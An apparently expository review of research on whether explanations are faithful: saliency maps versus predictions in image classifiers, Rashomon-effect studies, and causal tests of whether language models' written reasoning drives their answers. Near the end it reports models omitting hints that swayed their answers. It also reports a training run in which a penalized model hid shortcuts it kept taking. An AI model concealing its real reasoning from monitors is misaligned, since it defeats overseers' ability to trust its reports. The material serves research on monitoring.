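*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) draws a similar graph for language models' explanations of their own decisions, in which hidden factors influence both the decision and the explanation.

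The most direct test of the last arrow would be to force the prediction to a new value and see whether the explanation changes. But overwriting a classifier's final output doesn't change its weights or the image, so the gradient map for a given class would stay the same. To make the network itself predict something different, a researcher has to change the input or the weights, and both also affect the map.

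Changing the input is less informative than changing the training settings. A new photograph has different edges, so even an edge detector would produce a different map, and this change would often coincide with a change in the prediction. Changing the settings keeps the photograph the same, and because the experimenter chooses them before training, nothing else can have influenced both the settings and the outcome. A difference between networks trained with different settings is therefore a causal effect of those settings, as in a randomised drug trial.

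For one input x and two settings h and h′, there are two treatment effects to compare:

- effect on the prediction = distance between Y(h, x) and Y(h′, x)
- effect on the explanation = distance between E(h, x) and E(h′, x)

The outcomes are awkward to compare because a prediction is a short list of class scores, while a saliency map has a value for every pixel. Subtracting one map from another gives a third map instead of a single number. Karimi and colleagues therefore use a kernel, which is a function k(u, v) that measures how similar two objects are. It defines a distance between them:

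distance(u, v)² = k(u, u) + k(v, v) − 2k(u, v)

A common kernel is exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2), where ‖u − v‖ is the straight-line distance between u and v. This kernel equals 1 for identical objects and approaches 0 for very different ones, so the kernel distance lies between 0 and √2, or about 1.41, whether the objects are lists of ten numbers or whole images. To compare groups of networks instead of single ones, we replace each of the three terms with an average over pairs of networks.

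### Thirty thousand small networks

Measuring these effects requires many networks that differ in their settings. Karimi and colleagues used 30,000 image classifiers, each with three layers and only 4,970 weights, on four datasets. They produced saliency maps with four methods, including SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, and sorted the networks into eight groups by accuracy. Within each group, they correlated the effects on the prediction with the effects on the explanation. If a map depends on the prediction, a change of settings that alters the prediction a lot should usually alter the map a lot too.

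As a reference for how strong the relationship could be, they included an "explanation" that simply copies the prediction. The settings can affect this copy only through the prediction.

A correlation alone doesn't show that the prediction influences the explanation, because two effects of a common cause are often correlated even if neither influences the other. Karimi and colleagues therefore also shuffled the predictions, which breaks the link between each explanation and its own prediction. Any effect the settings still have on the explanation after shuffling can't pass through that prediction, so this separates the settings' direct effect on the explanation from their indirect effect through the prediction.

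For two of the four methods, the correlation between the effects rose with the accuracy of the networks, but the gap to the copied prediction widened in the best networks, the ones people are most likely to use. The settings affected SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM mostly directly, and only a little through the prediction. Karimi and colleagues conclude that the relationship between explanation and prediction is "far from ideal".

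Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests. The two results are compatible, because Grad-CAM maps can depend heavily on the weights without following the prediction.

The gap may be wider because accurate networks mostly give the same, correct answers. Changing the settings then has little effect on the predictions, but it can still change how the network arrives at them, and the maps may reflect this.

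### What a weak link means

The evidence comes from networks with only 4,970 weights, whereas image classifiers in everyday use often have millions, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on larger networks. The split into direct and indirect effects is also approximate. Researchers can hold a mediator at exactly its previous value inside a single network, but retraining a network with new settings changes the prediction and everything else at once, so shuffling is only a substitute for holding the prediction fixed.

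The meaning of "direct" matters even more. Training settings cannot reach into a saliency map. They influence the trained weights, and the saliency method computes the map from the weights and the image. With the weights added, the main part of the graph becomes

settings → weights → prediction, and weights → explanation

A direct effect of the settings is an effect of the weights that does not pass through the prediction. We should expect such an effect if an explanation describes how a network works, since different weights can produce the same prediction.

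Suppose one training setting produces example network A and another produces example network B. The two networks make the same prediction on every input, so the choice of setting has no effect on the prediction. To get a gradient map, we take the slope of each network's internal sum in the direction that favours an output of 1. When a, b and c are all 1, raising any input slightly raises the sum in network A, so the gradient is (1, 1, 1). In network B, both alarms are far enough below their thresholds that small input changes have no effect, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0).

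| Explanation at a = b = c = 1 | Network A | Network B | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied prediction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values with a baseline of zeros | (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) | (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) | 0 |
| Gradient | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 1.25 |

The squared straight-line distance between the two gradients is 3, so the kernel is exp(−1.5), or about 0.22, and the kernel distance is √(2 − 0.45), or about 1.25. Three zeros describe network B's logic poorly, but the gradient is the only explanation in the table that distinguishes the networks. It is also the only one the measure would penalize, because it changes while the prediction stays the same. The measure would penalize a perfect account of each network's logic for the same reason.

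The copied prediction gets the best possible result but explains nothing. It is useful as an upper limit on how closely an explanation can follow a prediction, but it would be a bad target for new methods. When the link is weak, the measure doesn't show whether the map doesn't reflect what the network does or describes something about the network that can't be seen in the prediction.

Karimi and colleagues describe their work as "a promising first step" towards a quantitative measure of the relationship between explanation and prediction, which could also inform the design of new explanation methods. Developing the measure is a reasonable aim, but someone designing new methods would also need to know why an explanation changes when the prediction does not.

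### Explanations of equally accurate models

Pairs like networks A and B also occur in practice. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models fit the same data equally well. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), which studies models of driving scenes, defines a Rashomon set as models that are trained on the same data and have an error within a small tolerance of the best model's. If explanations differ within such a set, they differ between models with nearly the same accuracy.

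In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) tested this with networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They trained 100 networks on each of three tables of measurements and 20 on news articles, and kept those whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. The average distance between the remaining networks' predicted probabilities ranged from only 0.002 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for cases on which two networks agreed, the inputs identified as most important differed greatly in nearly all combinations of dataset and explanation method.

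The size of the disagreement depended on the measure. On the simpler tables, gradient-based explanations were close together by straight-line distance, even though their lists of top inputs often differed. The common kernel above uses straight-line distance, so a study that compared lists of top inputs instead might reach a different conclusion about how far an explanation had moved.

Some of the variation can also come from the explanation method, because KernelSHAP and LIME estimate their scores from random samples. Müller and colleagues found that the default number of samples in a popular software package was too low for many of the networks, so two runs on the same network and input could give different scores. They raised the number before comparing networks.

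Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training examples, or only in which units dropout switched off. On tables of measurements, changing the starting weights generally led to the least agreement about which inputs mattered most. On images, where they used ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer network, the three sources of randomness had more similar effects.

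Varying the starting weights also often caused more disagreement about individual predictions than varying the other two sources did, though fewer of the resulting networks came close to the best accuracy. More near-best networks did not reliably lead to more disagreement about predictions or explanations. The link between changes in prediction and changes in explanation may therefore depend on which part of training a researcher intervenes on.

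None of this shows whether the differing explanations are correct. That question is easier to answer for linear models, because their weights show how much each input counts. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. There was one model for each combination of 100 ways of dividing the data into training and test sets and 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small.

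Models with strong and weak regularisation differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 divisions under strong regularisation and in none under weak. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87. The differences followed the strength of regularisation, so they were not random noise.

By Karimi and colleagues' measure, this setting has a large effect on the explanation and probably a small one on the prediction. The explanations describe the models correctly, because the models do put weight on different genes, but reading either list as a fact about cancer would be a mistake. Researchers often try to avoid this mistake by averaging explanations over many settings. In Bensmail's simulations of this practice, the averaged list shared 41 of its 50 genes with the list from a single fitted model, and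 the range of settings the researcher chose to average over mostly determined which model that was.

Explanations can also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared importance scores (Shapley values) for pairs of models that gave the same yes/no answers, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' scores was below 0.5. The scores mostly agreed between models of the same type but often disagreed between tree-based and linear models. In one example, both models classify a defendant as high risk, but the tree-based model's top factor is prior convictions and the linear model's is age.

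This disagreement is consistent with the table above, where Shapley values are identical for networks A and B. Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs and the distribution of inputs, as Thackshanaramana also notes, and A and B give the same output for every possible input. The compared models only had to give the same yes/no answers on the cases in a dataset. They can still assign different probabilities to those cases, or give different answers to the altered inputs used in the Shapley calculation. The disagreement therefore reveals differences in the models' outputs, even if the usual check of their answers would miss them. Shapley values cannot reveal differences in logic between models that always give the same output.

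### Policies that behave identically

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, studied a case closer to that of networks A and B. They trained 100 neural networks to drive a simulated taxi, which must pick up and deliver passengers without running out of fuel. All the networks learned from the same list of correct actions and differed only in their random seed. To compare the networks' behaviour exactly, they used a model checker, a program that works through every state a system can reach. For a task of five jobs, 82 of the 100 networks visited the same states, took the same actions and always completed the task.

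Gradient-based rankings of input importance still differed among these 82 networks. Fuel, for example, ranked second for some networks and third for others, and the passenger's location and destination also swapped ranks. The differences in the published rankings are mostly small, and the same input comes first in all of them.

The researchers then gave five of the networks more jobs than before. The table shows the probability of completing all of them.

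| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

The networks were therefore not interchangeable, and differences between their explanations could have been a useful warning. But Gross and colleagues did not test whether the rankings predict which networks will fail, and they leave that question to future work. The rankings also average over all states in the training list, including ones that the taxis never reach in the five-job task. The networks may act differently in those states, so some of the differences in ranking could come from behaviour that the model checking did not cover.

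*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that, because of the Rashomon effect, even a faithful explanation of a finished model can be arbitrary. This is true if the explanation is meant to tell us about the data or the task. It is less true for a loan applicant whom one particular network has turned down, because an accurate explanation of that network's decision is not arbitrary even if the choice of network was.

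### Maps that follow the image

A difference between two maps is only useful if it comes from something the networks do differently. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by changing what networks learned and then drawing maps of the same images. They used photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs, and trained three kinds of network:

- with a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which makes it a useful clue
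- with the watermark on half of each, which makes it useless
- with no watermarks at all

The first kind of network relied on the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 at distinguishing cats from dogs on test images where the watermark was a clue, but only 0.79 where it was not. The second kind scored 0.89 on both sets of images.

The saliency maps barely reflected this. Across five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, the area under a visible watermark generally received about twice the average importance for all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance. Whether the watermark had been a clue or useless in training explained only 2% to 3%. The area's importance was highest for the networks trained without watermarks.

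In this experiment, a change in training altered how the networks made their predictions but hardly altered the maps. These maps deserve a low score, unlike the gradient in the example of networks A and B. The result also casts doubt on a well-known success from 2019, when a saliency method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses and seemed to show that the network relied on it. When Clark and colleagues used the same method with the same parameters, it highlighted watermarks whether or not the network had a reason to use them.

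To find out what drives the maps, they repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low numbers. This didn't change the picture itself and had little effect on accuracy. But SHAP and one other method gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without the watermark. These methods apparently respond to the size of the pixel values, probably because they multiply by them, as Adebayo and colleagues had observed.

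Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the importance scores before comparing them. Adebayo and colleagues had found that the signs in an Integrated Gradients map change as soon as the top layers are randomised, while the sizes of the scores stay similar. Keeping the signs might therefore have made the three kinds of network easier to tell apart. The two-object tests gave a more favourable result, perhaps because both objects were easy to see, so visibility alone could not determine which one the map highlighted.

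## Whether written reasoning causes a language model's answer

A chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, can cause that answer, unlike a saliency map, which is computed after the network has made its prediction. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes each token from all the text before it. When it computes the answer, its input includes the reasoning, so the reasoning may be a mediator between the question and the answer.

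When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, its input for the answer includes both the question and that reasoning. The model may still work out the answer directly from the question, whatever reasoning it has written. Researchers can test whether the written reasoning causes the answer by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

Whether written reasoning causes a model's answer and whether it accurately reports the model's computation are separate questions. Suppose a user says the answer is probably C, which leads the model to write an argument for C that doesn't mention the user's remark. The model then takes its answer from the argument. The argument causes the answer, since a different argument would have led to a different answer, but it misleads anyone who wants to know why the model chose C. A model might also solve an easy sum internally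 and write down steps that match what it did. Those steps are accurate, but they don't cause the answer, which would be the same if someone garbled them.

### Four causal structures

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, study three variables: the instruction, the reasoning and the answer. The question stays fixed, so "instruction" means the rest of the prompt, such as the description of the task and any remarks by the user. The answer can depend on the reasoning, on the instruction, on both or on neither, which gives four structures:

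| Structure | Does changing the reasoning change the answer? | Does changing the instruction change the answer if the reasoning stays fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Yes | No |
| Common cause | No | Yes |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation | No | No |

In a chain, which Bao and colleagues consider ideal, the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. In a common-cause structure, the instruction affects both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning is only a commentary on an answer the model reaches without it. In isolation, the model answers from the question alone, or at random.

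The researchers tested the link from reasoning to answer by keeping the instruction and replacing the reasoning with either correct or corrupted steps. They corrupted arithmetic by inserting random digits, and logic problems by negating the last third of the statements. They tested the link from instruction to answer by keeping the reasoning word for word and either rewording the instruction or adding a remark such as "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer. This test measures a controlled direct effect, with the reasoning as the mediator. They counted a link as present if accuracy changed significantly.

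The table shows the accuracy of a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. GSM8K is a collection of school-level word problems.

| What the model received | Addition | Multiplication | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal instruction, its own reasoning | 0.782 | 0.454 | 0.742 |
| Corrupted reasoning | 0.764 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
| Correct reasoning | 0.768 | 0.638 | 1.000 |
| Reworded instruction | 0.532 | 0.488 | 0.742 |
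| Instruction that suggests a wrong answer | 0.228 | 0.412 | 0.746 |

On addition problems, corrupted reasoning lowered accuracy by only 0.018, while suggesting a wrong answer lowered it by 0.554, so the structure is a common cause. On GSM8K, corrupted reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.724 and the suggestion had no significant effect, so the structure is a chain. On multiplication problems, corrupted reasoning made every answer wrong. The suggestion also lowered accuracy, from 0.642 to 0.488, when the model was given correct steps, so the structure is a full connection.

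GPT-3.5 seems to have made little use of its written steps in addition problems. Corrupting the steps had only a small effect, which could have been due to overdetermination if the model can both add the numbers itself and read the sum off the steps. But then correct steps should have fixed many of the sums that the model got wrong, and they did not. Bao and colleagues also found that the steps and answers didn't match at a rate of 65% for GPT-3.5 and 74% for the stronger GPT-4, mostly because wrong steps were followed by the right sum. In GSM8K they found no mismatches for either model.

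Across four models and six tasks, only 4 of the 24 combinations were chains. Ten were full connections, five common causes and five isolation. GPT-4 was much more accurate than GPT-3.5 but had no more chains.

These labels are cruder than the measurements behind them because they depend on whether each effect is statistically significant. A wrong suggestion lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 0.017 on a set of 600 logic problems and by 0.025 on a set of 204. Only the first drop was significant, because the second set was smaller. A full connection can therefore be mislabeled as a chain when the sample is too small to detect one of the effects.

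### Models trained to reason

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came before reasoning models, which produce a long stretch of exploratory "thinking" before their written steps and answer. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to these models by treating the thinking as a fourth variable. It compared two ways of training them. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model tries many problems and receives a reward when its final answer is right. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the reasoning text of a stronger one.

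The models trained mainly by reinforcement learning were closer to the chain structure. QwQ-32B, an open model trained almost entirely this way, had a chain on five of six tasks. A distilled model built from the same base had a chain on three, no more than an instruction-tuned model from that base. The distilled model was more accurate than the instruction-tuned one, so distillation improved the answers without changing what they depended on.

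Fu and colleagues also trained a small model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The number of tasks labelled as a chain rose from one to four out of six, including three sets of logic problems unlike the training problems. However, the average effect of corrupted reasoning fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7% of the largest possible effect. The labels changed because wrong suggestions had less influence on four of the tasks, though on one of these it fell only from 3.1% to 1.9%. On addition, their influence rose from 7.2% to 20.4%. The training therefore made the model harder to mislead on most tasks, but did not make it rely more on its written reasoning.

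DeepSeek-R1, a large open model trained with both methods, also had a chain on five of six tasks. MATH500 contains competition-style math problems, and the last three rows cover logic problems.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Thinking scrambled | Later steps scrambled | Wrong answer suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.6% | 99.4% | 27.8% | 97.8% |
| Multiplication | 99.0% | 98.8% | 65.2% | 98.2% |
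| MATH500 | 96.2% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| ProofWriter | 89.3% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 88.7% |
| FOLIO | 79.9% | 78.4% | 63.7% | 79.4% |
| LogiQA | 80.7% | 80.6% | 74.0% | 81.2% |

Scrambling the later steps had a significant effect on every task, but scrambling the thinking had no significant effect on any of them. This is puzzling, because a reasoning model uses its thinking to explore the problem and check its ideas. The likely explanation is that the researchers left the later steps unchanged when they scrambled the thinking. Like the gas level in the grill example, DeepSeek-R1's thinking may affect the answer only through the later steps. To measure its total effect, a researcher would have to scramble the thinking and then let the model write the later steps again.

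The figures may also understate the effect of the later steps, because the researchers left the thinking intact when they scrambled those steps, and it may have contained the answer. That would explain why accuracy on MATH500 was still 85.8%. Scrambling both at once would show whether one was a backup for the other. QwQ-32B was a partial exception to the pattern, since scrambling its thinking mattered on four of the six tasks even with the later steps fixed.

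The new tests also changed the classification of GPT-4 on GSM8K from a chain, as it was labeled in 2024, to isolation. Fu and colleagues no longer used correct reasoning as an intervention, and they found that corrupted reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 94.6% to 93.2%. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, for which these problems were harder, had dropped almost to zero. This suggests that a model depends on its written steps mainly when it cannot solve the problem without them.

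### Easy and hard questions

Jia and Mu (2026) tested this idea in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue from there. A wrong final answer suggests that the model followed the error. The table gives the share of wrong final answers for Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights and two other models of similar size. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning puzzles.

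| Test set | Gemma 2's normal accuracy | Gemma 2, wrong after corruption | Llama 3.1, wrong after corruption | Distilled DeepSeek model, wrong after corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma 2, the share rose from 3.9% to 22.3% to 40.9% as the questions got harder. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed errors more often. The distilled DeepSeek model followed few errors, and its share did not rise steadily, perhaps because it had learned to check its work.

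Jia and Mu corrupted GSM8K by changing numbers and the other two test sets by inserting misleading statements, so the type of corruption could explain the differences between the sets. To check this, they also inserted misleading statements in GSM8K, which led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases, and changed numbers in the multi-step arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, which did so in 64.5%. The size of the numerical change made little difference. Among 29 MMLU subjects with the same question format and the same kinds of corruption, the share of cases in which corruption led to wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

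The wrong continuations repeated more of the words specific to the corrupted step than the right ones did. This suggests that the error itself carried over into the models' later reasoning, rather than that any disturbance would have disrupted them on a hard question.

In a regression on all the results for Gemma, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of corruption for 0.8%. That small share understates how much the type can matter. On multi-step arithmetic, changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, compared with only 18.6% for misleading statements.

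Some of the labels were also wrong. Two people checked 500 continuations without seeing the original labels, and always agreed on whether the model had followed the error. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, they found that the model had followed it in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the paper's labels. The automatic scoring had marked some right answers as wrong when the answer was a word or a letter. The human checkers' figures were 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the share still rises with difficulty, but by less than in the paper's headline figures.

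A right answer is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model ignored the corrupted step or that it noticed and corrected it. Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases using another language model as the judge. The share of right answers judged to have ignored the step ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded the judge's instructions.

Comparing these results with those for GPT-3.5 reveals another difficulty with judging by continuation. Corrupted reasoning severely reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, while Gemma rarely went wrong on the same kind of problem. The interventions differed as well as the models. Bao and colleagues replaced numbers in the reasoning and then asked for the answer, whereas Jia and Mu changed one step, left the earlier ones intact, and let the model go on writing. A model that recovers may have ignored its written reasoning, or it may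 have used the intact steps to write new ones and taken its answer from those. Jia and Mu call the reasoning on easy questions "decorative", which is accurate only if the model ignored it.

They also found that classifiers could predict from Gemma's internal values, with up to 86% accuracy, whether the model would follow an error. But pushing the values along a direction that predicts this did not change the behaviour. A stronger intervention along eight directions at once changed it in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the error. As in the earlier studies of hidden units, finding information in a network was easier than finding what controls its behaviour.

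### Editing rubrics and checklists

When a model's free-form reasoning is edited, there is no exact rule for how its answer should change. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which the intermediate text fully determines the answer. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, a model fills in a rubric of true/false entries with fixed weights, and the grade is the weighted sum of the entries. Flipping an entry changes the correct grade by a known amount. In the other tasks, the intermediate text consists of answers to fact-checking questions, a query about a table, or a record of a program's variables as it runs.

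The researchers tested 12 models. They measured how often the answer matched the model's own rubric or record, how often it matched after an edit, and how often it matched both times. On three of the four tasks, the rate for both was about 20 percentage points below the rate for the model's own version. Part of this gap is automatic, because passing two tests can never be more common than passing the first. The separate rates are more informative:

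| Model and task | Answer matches the model's own version | Answer matches the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights), grading | 70% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 (32 billion weights), grading | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 3 (32 billion weights), running code | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 (235 billion weights), running code | 74% | 17% |

In the grading task, the large models followed edited entries as often as their own. In the code task, they mostly did not follow the edits, probably because a capable model can work out the program's result from the code itself. Reasoning and answer can agree because both are right, so their agreement is poor evidence that the reasoning caused the answer.

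Models were also generally better at following an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected it, so a teacher who corrects the rubric may not succeed in correcting the grade.

Somov and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling an 8-billion-weight Qwen model to treat the edited text as the ultimate truth raised its combined rate for grading from 52% to 63%, but lowered its rate for fact-checking from 31% to 21%. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edit raised the grading rate to 73% and left the fact-checking rate almost unchanged. The most effective remedy was to have the model pass the text to an external program that computed the answer, which reduced the gap to less than 3 points in most cases. The text is then a cause of the answer by design, as long as the model copies it correctly.

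### Which steps and which features matter

Experiments that corrupt reasoning usually look only at the final answer, but each step can also influence later steps. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure these influences within a single chain of thought. Their method, AttriCoT, removes each step or sentence of the question in turn and runs the model on what remains. It records how probable the model finds each later step, using the average logarithm of the probability per token, and fits the equation

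score of step t = constant + sum of the importances of the earlier parts that are present

Each removal requires one run, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning. In four reasoning models, the first steps depended heavily on the question. This dependence then fell and later rose again, possibly because the models check their results against the question.

To evaluate AttriCoT, Wei and colleagues removed the parts it ranked highest and measured how much less probable the later steps became. AttriCoT beat the other methods in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. But the test favours AttriCoT because both use almost the same measurement. The equation also assumes that influences add together. If two steps both state that a box holds 12 apples, removing either may have little effect, and both will get low scores even if the answer depends on that fact.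 Removing pairs as well improved the rankings only slightly, and a sum cannot represent one step being a backup for another.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look inside the model for the influence of written reasoning. They run the model once with only the question and once with the question and the reasoning, and keep the cases where both runs give the same answer. They use a sparse autoencoder to list the features active at the answer position in each run. In the run without reasoning, they then remove the features that were active in both runs and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

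Removing the shared features lowered this probability substantially, while removing the same number of other active features hardly changed it. The amount of overlap between the two runs poorly predicted the size of the fall. Some of the influential features corresponded to nothing in the written reasoning. The experiment shows that the model relies on much of the same internal content with and without written reasoning. It does not show that writing the reasoning helped produce the answer, because the answer was the same in both runs.

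### Making the answer depend on the text

Researchers can also try to build the chain structure into a model. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, do this in two stages. They first train the model on altered examples:

- the same question with different reasoning, which leads to a different answer
- a misleading instruction with the original reasoning and answer
- no question, only the reasoning and the answer

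The model learns to give the answer that fits the reasoning in each case. When it later answers new questions, the researchers also keep the answer from attending to the question, so it can draw directly only on the reasoning and, in multiple-choice tasks, the answer options. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on easy science questions.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Answer changes when dots replace the reasoning | Answer changes when the question changes but the reasoning stays |
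|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| Blocking only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% |

Most of the gain comes from blocking the model from looking back at the question. This is unsurprising, because a model that sees neither the question nor its reasoning, only dots, has little information left to answer with. If it guessed at random among four options, it would change its answer about three quarters of the time. Accuracy did not fall, which is the more useful finding because it shows that the reasoning on these questions contained enough for the model to answer.

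Blocking does not completely close the direct route from question to answer. While the model writes its reasoning, it still has access to the question, and the internal values it computes then may carry information that the words do not. On yes/no questions, the researchers also had to leave the statement being judged visible. On these questions, changing the question while keeping the reasoning changed Llama's answer in 48.0% of cases, up from 38.2% in the original model.

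### Hints that go unmentioned

Even if the prompt affects a model's answer only through the written reasoning, that reasoning could still hide why the model favours the answer. To test whether the reasoning is an accurate report, researchers add something to the prompt that they know will influence the answer, then check whether it is mentioned in the reasoning.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose B on the next question too, and wrote detailed arguments for it even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' explanations never mentioned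 the pattern.

Reasoning models are better than other models at reporting what influenced their answers, but they still often leave it out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into prompts. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Comparing a model's answers with and without a hint measures the hint's total effect. The hint may change the reasoning, which then changes the answer, or it may affect the answer directly. To measure the natural indirect effect, a researcher can delete the hint but keep the reasoning that the model wrote with it. To measure the direct effect, a researcher can add the hint but keep the reasoning that the model wrote without it, as Bao and colleagues did with wrong suggestions. Reasoning that doesn't mention the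 hint leaves out an influence on the answer in both cases, but only a direct effect shows that the hint influenced the answer without acting through the written reasoning.

Hints are artificial, and a model may treat them differently from the ordinary contents of a question. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead study concepts already in the question, such as a person's gender or a patient's symptoms. They have a language model rewrite each question with one concept changed, and estimate how much the change affects the answer, much as researchers do for image classifiers. They then compare these effects with how often each concept appears as a reason in the model's explanations, and count the explanations as more faithful the more closely the two match.

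In questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations concealed the influence of people's identities. In medical questions, some made misleading claims about which evidence had affected the decision. Rewriting a question to change one concept and measuring the effect on the answer can reveal both an influential concept that the explanation omits and an irrelevant one that it cites, whereas a hint experiment reveals only the omission. However, if the rewritten question differs in more than the intended concept, the measured effect will combine several influences.

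### When training penalises the reasoning

Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less accurate report of what the model does. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

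The model could avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its written reasoning while still taking it. In causal terms, the penalty acted on the link between the model's computation and what it reported. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, as in the experiments by Fu and colleagues, rewards only the final answer, so it puts no such direct pressure on the wording of the reasoning.

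The incident also complicates using hint experiments as a training target. If a developer rewarded a model for mentioning hints, the model might learn to mention them whether or not they affected its answer. Checking the model's report against an intervention, as Matton and colleagues do, would reveal this.

### Whether chain of thought counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that chain of thought alone is not enough to explain a model. By their standard, an explanation is faithful only if it describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation. The conclusion must depend on the stated steps, and those steps must include every critical cause. Besides the hint experiments, they cite cases in which a model corrected an error without saying so. In their example, a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 but uses the correct value of 13 in a later step, so following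 the written steps literally would not lead to its answer.

One study traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough estimate of the sum with other calculations, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one. This is good evidence that models can misdescribe their own arithmetic, but weaker evidence about chain of thought, because the model gave its description after the answer, too late to affect it.

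This matters in practice because many researchers rely on chain of thought as an explanation. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depended on the reasoning being a faithful account of the computation. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 made such a claim.

Zaman and Srivastava caution that hint experiments can overstate how unfaithful written reasoning is. One reason to agree is that any readable account of billions of calculations has to leave things out, so an omission does not always make the account false. A hint can also lead a model to an argument that it then uses to reach its answer. Reasoning that leaves out the hint is then incomplete, but it still shows part of how the model reached the answer. The results on hard questions also support this view, since a model is using its written reasoning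 when errors in that reasoning lead it to a wrong answer.

The two sides disagree less than the title of Barez and colleagues' paper suggests. Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using chain of thought to communicate with models and monitor them, and they do not demand that the text list every calculation. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which omissions are serious. Leaving out how a model recalls that 6 + 9 is 15 harms nobody, but a patient could be harmed if the model leaves out that it chose a diagnosis because the user suggested it.

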